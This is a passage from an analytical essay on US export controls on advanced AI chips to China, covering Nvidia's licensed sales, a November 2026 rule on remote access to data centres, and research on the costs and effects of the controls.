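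Sales then rose quickly and stopped. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. If these had all been H200s at $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, which is below the number allowed to one of the two companies. On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping the licensed products. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The company also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). Nvidia announced the halt itself, and the January licensing policy did not change with it.

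### Renting instead of buying

After BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, which had rewritten the relevant passages, some exporters wondered whether Chinese companies still needed a licence to buy advanced chips outside China. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that they did. The requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule did not affect it, according to the legal commentary *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce protested, but the lawyers Liu (2026) consulted for *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* considered the guidance a clarification, not a new restriction.

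In 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another legal analysis. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 in Malaysia could therefore rent thousands of them there. Chinese firms increasingly rented chips this way to train their models. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to this kind of access.

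The gap became harder to ignore with the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials were investigating for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. In November 2026, reports emerged that the Commerce Department had paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department had also delayed for months a proposal to add Megaspeed to the Entity List, although the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and others wanted it to act. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, recounts these events. Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to the list on 23 November.

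If the reports are right, the case involves both the yard, which had left out rented computing, and the fence, because BIS had hesitated to use its existing power to act against a particular buyer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had raised the question of remote access as early as 2023, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described the new rule as long awaited several days before it appeared. Some accounts nevertheless treat the rule as a product of the scandal, and Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response. The scandal more likely affected the timing, and perhaps also who controlled the drafting. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency's press release, states that the rule was "written by and at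 the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an unusual thing for an agency to announce about its own rule.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on publication. It has four main parts.

**Data centres.** BIS still does not require a licence to rent out a computer, but it does control exports of the chips. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that this will happen, so a seller cannot safely avoid asking who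 the data centre's customers will be.

The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives the following conversion:

- TPP of one H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
- Chips at the threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

The same threshold corresponds to about 5,070 H20s but only about 330 B200s, so it will tighten as chips improve.

A cluster of 760 H100s is small by the standards of leading AI companies. Running at 40% of full speed, it would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. So the threshold is far below what a company needs to train a leading model from scratch. BIS wanted to cover running advanced models as well as training them, and a low threshold also makes it harder for a customer to assemble a large cluster from small rentals.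 For the same reason, data centres networked to work as one count together, as Morrison Foerster point out.

If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after the sale, its owner or operator also needs a licence, even if they were not a party to the original export. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". The rule also covers American chips built into foreign-made equipment, however small their share of its value. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged.

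Two features make the controls less strict than they might be. BIS will review applications case by case, without a presumption of denial, and it exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS considers these systems less dangerous, but the same chips can also run language models, so the exemption depends on data centre operators knowing what their customers are doing.

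Exporters now need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. That exemption covers only the country requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia that rents to Chinese customers is still subject to the 12,000,000 limit. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS also threatens import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion.

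**Foundries.** In January 2025, BIS introduced a presumption that advanced logic chips are restricted AI chips. It has since removed some of the ways a foundry could overcome that presumption when the chip's designer, or the designer's parent company, is based in a place to which AI chips can't be exported without a licence. BIS aims to gain oversight of companies, especially Chinese ones, that have their advanced chips made in third countries.

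BIS formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights and several licence exceptions. It kept an exception for companies that make advanced chips and equipment, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. It also restored the older requirements for the groups of countries covered in 2023. These requirements again don't apply to Poland and Switzerland, but they now apply to Singapore, which the 2023 rule had left out.

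### Beijing, Congress and the missing slogan

The rule appeared days before Trump left for Shenzhen to meet Xi, while the Affiliates Rule was still suspended for the sake of the truce. The administration was evidently willing to bargain over some controls and impose others in the same month. Moolenaar welcomed the rule as "an important step" in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), a statement from the Select Committee on the CCP. China's Ministry of Commerce said on 17 November that it firmly opposed the rule and that the rule was disrupting chip supply chains.

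Further controls may follow. On 29 November Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said that Washington would tighten its controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026). He also promised stricter procedures for selling the next generation of chips. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, expected both parties to support export control legislation in the next Congress. One candidate is the CHIPS Security Act, introduced in both chambers in May 2025, which would require exported chips to include a way to track them.

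No official of the second Trump administration is known to have adopted "small yard, high fence", and nobody has coined an equally popular replacement. The press release for the November rule contains neither the phrase nor a promise to keep the list of controlled technologies short. It pairs the protection of sensitive technology with "promoting the global adoption of American technology". It also uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", following an executive order that changed the term.

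## The dispute over how far the controls spread and whether they worked

By the time Biden left office, critics had been arguing for almost two years that the slogan did not describe his policy. Most thought the yard had grown too big, though a few thought it was too small or that the problem was the fence.

### How big the yard became

Anyone can check which chips the October 2023 rule covers by comparing its limits with the chips' data sheets. Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, did this for more than 100 chips in *A Bigger Yard, A Higher Fence* (2023). They found that the rule covered many besides those needed to train the most advanced AI models, including weaker data-centre chips and the fastest gaming chips. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, could go to China only after the exporter notified BIS. A Baidu subsidiary in Vietnam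 could still buy the same card without a licence.

Dohmen and Feldgoise thought officials had tried to limit the growth by using the density and data-centre tests to leave out discontinued chips and ordinary gaming cards. They classed the 43 additional countries as a higher fence, although a French cloud company that now needed a licence to put H100s in Saudi Arabia might well have seen the change as a larger yard. CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* took a milder view of the same rule, finding no "major departure from the original intention". Both assessments can be right, because the original intention was to keep as large a lead as possible.

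Some of the disagreement comes from whether people count the controlled technologies, as Sullivan did, or their uses. Brookings, the think tank that hosted Sullivan's April 2023 speech, published a response by Josh Gotbaum, a former assistant secretary of defense, who called the yard "hardly small" because the same AI techniques would go into electric cars, aircraft and countless commercial services. Gotbaum was counting uses, and by that measure even a one-line control on AI chips is enormous.

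Geoffrey Gertz, who had worked on Biden's National Security Council, made a broader argument in CNAS's *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024), which first appeared in the *New York Times*. He wrote that the strategy's goals of fundamentally changing the geopolitics of technology and leaving the world's economic order undisturbed were "inherently in conflict." The history of the rules supports him, since each extension that helped preserve the US lead also disrupted more trade.

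Gertz also expected Trump to make full use of the tools that Biden's team had been reluctant to use broadly. This prediction was about half right. The Affiliates Rule and the brief ban on chip design software fit it, but the end of the AI Diffusion Rule and the H200 licences do not.

Paul Triolo argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* (2026), an essay for the Asia Society, that officials never clearly established what counted as "advanced", so the yard kept expanding. He acknowledges that the 2022 rules set numerical thresholds, but he objects mainly to where BIS drew the line for logic chips, at the 16/14-nanometre generation, when leading manufacturers were already producing at 7 and 5. Triolo is a partner at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy that advises businesses, some of which would presumably gain from looser controls.

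Triolo is right about the industry, but drawing the line at the frontier would have defeated the purpose of the rules, because Chinese factories could have bought American machines to make equivalents of the A100, a 7-nanometre chip. He would now move the line to 3 or 2 nanometres and lift all controls on memory, which would change the policy, not just clarify it. He also objects that the thresholds became outdated and that officials kept changing them. These complaints are compatible if he means that BIS changed the thresholds in the wrong direction, tightening its limits while the industry moved ahead.

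Chinese officials went further and called the controls a "technology blockade". According to China's account of a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Xi told Biden that a major country should not pursue "small yard, high fence". Triolo says the controls look to Beijing like a pretext for slowing China's economy, because its AI plans mostly concern civilian industry. Bob Davis, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter who also contributed to the Brookings collection, thought "blockade" was hyperbole but found the breadth of Washington's ambitions "astonishing". Beijing's suspicion has some basis, because an administration that wants the largest possible lead in chips wants China's chip industry to grow more slowly.

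Sullivan returned to Brookings in October 2024 and gave his fullest defence of the controls. According to the White House transcript, he listed four questions that officials asked before imposing a control: which technologies were, or would become, foundational to national security; where the United States had an advantage that rivals would try hard to erase, and where it was behind; whether those rivals could quickly find substitutes; and how broad a coalition would support the control. The last two questions largely overlap with Corson's fourth condition. Sullivan did not say which answers would keep a technology out of the yard.

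"The yard is small," he said, "and we're not looking to expand it needlessly." BIS issued both the December package of memory and machinery controls and the AI Diffusion Rule within the next three months.

Oren Cass, the head of the conservative think tank American Compass, had attacked the policy from the other side in the Brookings collection. He argued that "decoupling is essential", and that economic ties with China would damage American liberty and prosperity even if China disarmed tomorrow. He therefore objected to the military test itself, because he thought a yard containing only technologies that could tilt the military balance would be too small.

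### What the available numbers measure

The most reassuring figure for Sullivan's side is the small share of trade that needs a licence. The Congressional Research Service (2021) found that about 0.5% of American exports to China in 2019, or $500 million of $106.6 billion, required a licence from BIS. Another $1.2 billion was subject to a licence requirement but qualified for an exemption. A House committee later used a similar figure, about 1% in 2021, to argue for much stricter denial, reasoning that refusing licences for so little trade would hardly affect the total, according to the law firm summary *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach*.

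These figures predate the chip rules, and updated ones might mislead even more, because the share counts only goods that were exported. If officials refuse a licence or a seller decides not to apply, the sale isn't counted, so a complete ban on AI chips would make the controlled share of trade look smaller.

Market size is a more useful measure of how far the controls reach. An expert interviewed by The Wire China estimated that the chips restricted in October 2022 made up about 1 percent of global chip sales. That would be about $6 billion a year, based on the 2024 worldwide total of $631 billion given by ITIF (2025). The estimate quickly became outdated, as Nvidia's licensed sales to China reached $2.4 billion in a single quarter of 2026, even with both governments restricting them.

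Counts of Chinese companies on the Entity List are harder to compare than they look:

- In early 2023 the list included more than 639 parties based in China, Shepardson reported for Reuters.
- Cui's figure of just over 1,100 in September 2025 implies growth of about 70% since then.
- Triolo says that Washington has added over a thousand Chinese firms since 2022, which is difficult to reconcile with the other two unless he includes other lists.

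Counting entries also overstates the number of organisations listed, because some appear under aliases. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) found 1,120 Chinese entries on three BIS lists but only 732 distinct organisations, 425 of them on the Entity List.

Counting listed entities also gives a university laboratory the same weight as Huawei. According to BIS data reported by Export Compliance Daily (2024), applications to sell to listed Chinese companies rose from five in 2018 to 1,751 in 2021, when they made up about 28% of all applications for China. BIS attributed much of the increase to the addition of two companies, Huawei and SMIC.

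None of this shows how strict the controls were. Shepardson reported that BIS had refused about 30% of applications for China or returned them without a decision, so it approved most of them. But CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices* warns that such totals do not reveal how many of the items were highly sensitive. Chipmaking equipment clearly was, and Douglas Fuller (2023), a specialist in China's chip industry, found its licensing "surprisingly loose" after October 2022. He blamed the loose licensing for SMIC's ability to make the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone.

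American companies complain of the reverse problem. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) reports months-long licensing delays, mostly for items that Chinese customers can already get elsewhere. If so, those items would fail Corson's fourth condition. However, the council represents companies that do business in China, and only 31 of them answered its survey.

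### What the controls cost American suppliers

Crosignani and colleagues, two of whom work in the Federal Reserve system, have made the most careful estimate of the costs. They recorded when BIS added Chinese organisations to its lists and used a commercial database of supply relationships to find the organisations' American suppliers. They then compared those suppliers with firms of similar size in the same industry that exported to China but had no listed customers.

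Share prices of the affected suppliers fell about 2.5% more than standard market models predicted, from ten days before each announcement to twenty days after. The suppliers lost an average of $857 million in market value, or $130 billion in total across roughly 150 companies. Revenue, profitability, employment and bank lending also declined in the following years. The suppliers did not find a significant number of replacement customers at home or in allied countries within three years.

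They also cut ties with Chinese customers that were not on any list. Terminations of these relationships rose by 50% to 75%, and the number of new Chinese customers fell by 60% to 68%. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared further controls, or that an unlisted buyer would pass goods to a listed one. Exporters therefore treated the yard as bigger than BIS had drawn it, so counting listed companies or restricted chips does not fully measure its size.

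The $130 billion is a one-time fall in the companies' market value, not lost sales. The share-price data cover 2010 to 2022, so the study is almost entirely about company listings and provides little evidence on the nationwide chip controls. It also does not put a value on any gain in security. Triolo, whose comments the paper acknowledges, cites it as one of the few independent studies of the question.

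The results only partly support the old argument that lost sales leave companies with too little money for research. Capital spending did not fall significantly. *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), the researchers' own summary, interprets this as a sign that the controls hurt short-term profits more than long-term investment opportunities. Research budgets are separate from capital spending and may not have followed the same pattern.

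### Did the controls make China innovate faster?

The best causal evidence comes from an older and smaller set of controls. In 2007 BIS restricted exports of certain dual-use goods to China if the seller knew they were for military use. It had proposed a longer list but removed some products after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) matches the products to trade categories, 59 restricted and 18 removed, and compares Chinese firms that had imported restricted products before 2007 with firms that had imported only removed ones.

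At the first group of firms, the value of restricted goods imported from the United States fell by 89.5% relative to its earlier average. Imports of the same goods from the whole world fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. Research spending at these firms rose by 49.1% and patent applications by 41.3%. Among Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods, related patents rose by 361%, but from a low base. The figures imply a rise from about one patent a year for every fifty suppliers to one for every eleven.

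This is evidence that controls can backfire, but several things limit how far it applies to chips. BIS considered products' military value and whether China could get them elsewhere when deciding which to exclude, so the selection was not random. In one check that paired similar firms more closely, the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant, and in another most of the innovation results became less certain. A patent also does not mean that a firm can manufacture the technology. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra activity led to lasting improvements in technology, and the firms' sales and capital fell slightly compared with the control group.

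Triolo thinks the chip controls have had a similar effect on a much larger scale. A Chinese factory that cannot buy American machines has to try domestic ones, which helps their makers improve them. He regards memory chips as the clearest case, because they are easier to make than logic chips and do not need the most advanced lithography, the process that prints circuits on silicon. Chinese toolmakers can then apply what they learn from memory chips to logic chips.

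*America's Technology Siege Is Working*, a reply to Triolo also published by the Asia Society, disputes the pace and quality of this substitution. China had pursued self-sufficiency since 2014 and spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it. SMIC's most advanced process reportedly costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent and has about a third of the yield (the proportion of chips that work). The Chinese AI company Zhipu had to cut daily new sign-ups for a coding product to 20% of their previous level because it lacked computing power.

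The two essays agree more than their tone suggests, since both hold that the controls pushed Chinese firms towards domestic suppliers. Triolo emphasises what those suppliers learn from having customers, while the reply emphasises what the customers lose in the meantime. Both effects could be large, but the customers' losses would come sooner.

Both sides can find support in forecasts for Huawei, which show its production of AI chips growing very fast but falling further behind Nvidia's. CFR's *China’s AI Chip Deficit* generously assumes that Huawei's output will grow from 800,000 chips in 2025 to four million in 2027. Even then, the total computing power of that output would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's to 2%. It is uncertain how much of this is due to the controls, because Nvidia's own growth would have widened the gap anyway.

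The reply also argues that the fence was too low and the yard was not too large. It cites an indictment over $2.5 billion of servers made by the American company Supermicro. Smugglers allegedly got past the checks by relabelling shipments in a rented warehouse. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware, measured by the electricity it uses, ended up in China. That would be around a million chips, at about 1.5 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of the server and cooling. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells research on the chip industry.

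### The 2027 gap in computing power

Rhodium Group, which sells research to businesses, has tried to estimate what a higher fence would achieve. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, including chips they rent abroad. In one scenario, Trump bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent through the big American cloud providers. In the other, Washington enforces the limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Rhodium calculates that these measures would double the American advantage in 2027, from 6 times China's computing power to 12.

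| American computing power as a multiple of China's | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

The 2027 result depends on all three measures working together, and the United States has so far failed to stop the smuggling. By 2030, China's own factories matter about as much as American policy.

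The table also allows a rough test of Triolo's argument. If strict enforcement made Chinese production grow quickly and bargaining kept it slow, the American advantage in 2030 would be fivefold in both cases, but strict enforcement would have produced a bigger lead in the years before. On these numbers, even a strong backlash would not make strict enforcement the worse policy by 2030. It could still be worse afterwards, because China would have a more capable chip industry. Computing power is also only a rough guide to the military strength the controls were meant to limit.

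### What happened with CoCom

*Hard Then, Harder Now*, by the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, predicts that the controls will weaken with time whatever their early effects. They find that CoCom's list of restricted technology tended to grow for reasons that apply again today. Civilian technology was useful to the Soviet armed forces, presidents used export controls in foreign policy crises, and members of Congress attacked officials who seemed lenient. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno, "Every day I fought a battle to restrict the size of the yard." They argue that a longer list is harder to enforce and gives allies more reason to cheat.

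CoCom's own list later shrank, but it took the collapse of the Soviet bloc. The best-known leak does not fit the argument well. In the 1980s Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union milling machines that helped make its submarines quieter, and even the smallest yard would have included those machines. Toshiba had earlier refused to sell, but changed its mind when it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment, so the failure was a lack of discipline among allies.

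Lind and Mastanduno are more persuasive about what happens after a leak. The Soviet Union obtained much Western technology but struggled to use it. Managers at one chemical plant made the British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify using both hands and making three turns counterclockwise. Chinese firms are far better at absorbing and improving what they acquire, so a smuggled machine or chip is likely to be worth more to China than one was to the Soviet Union.
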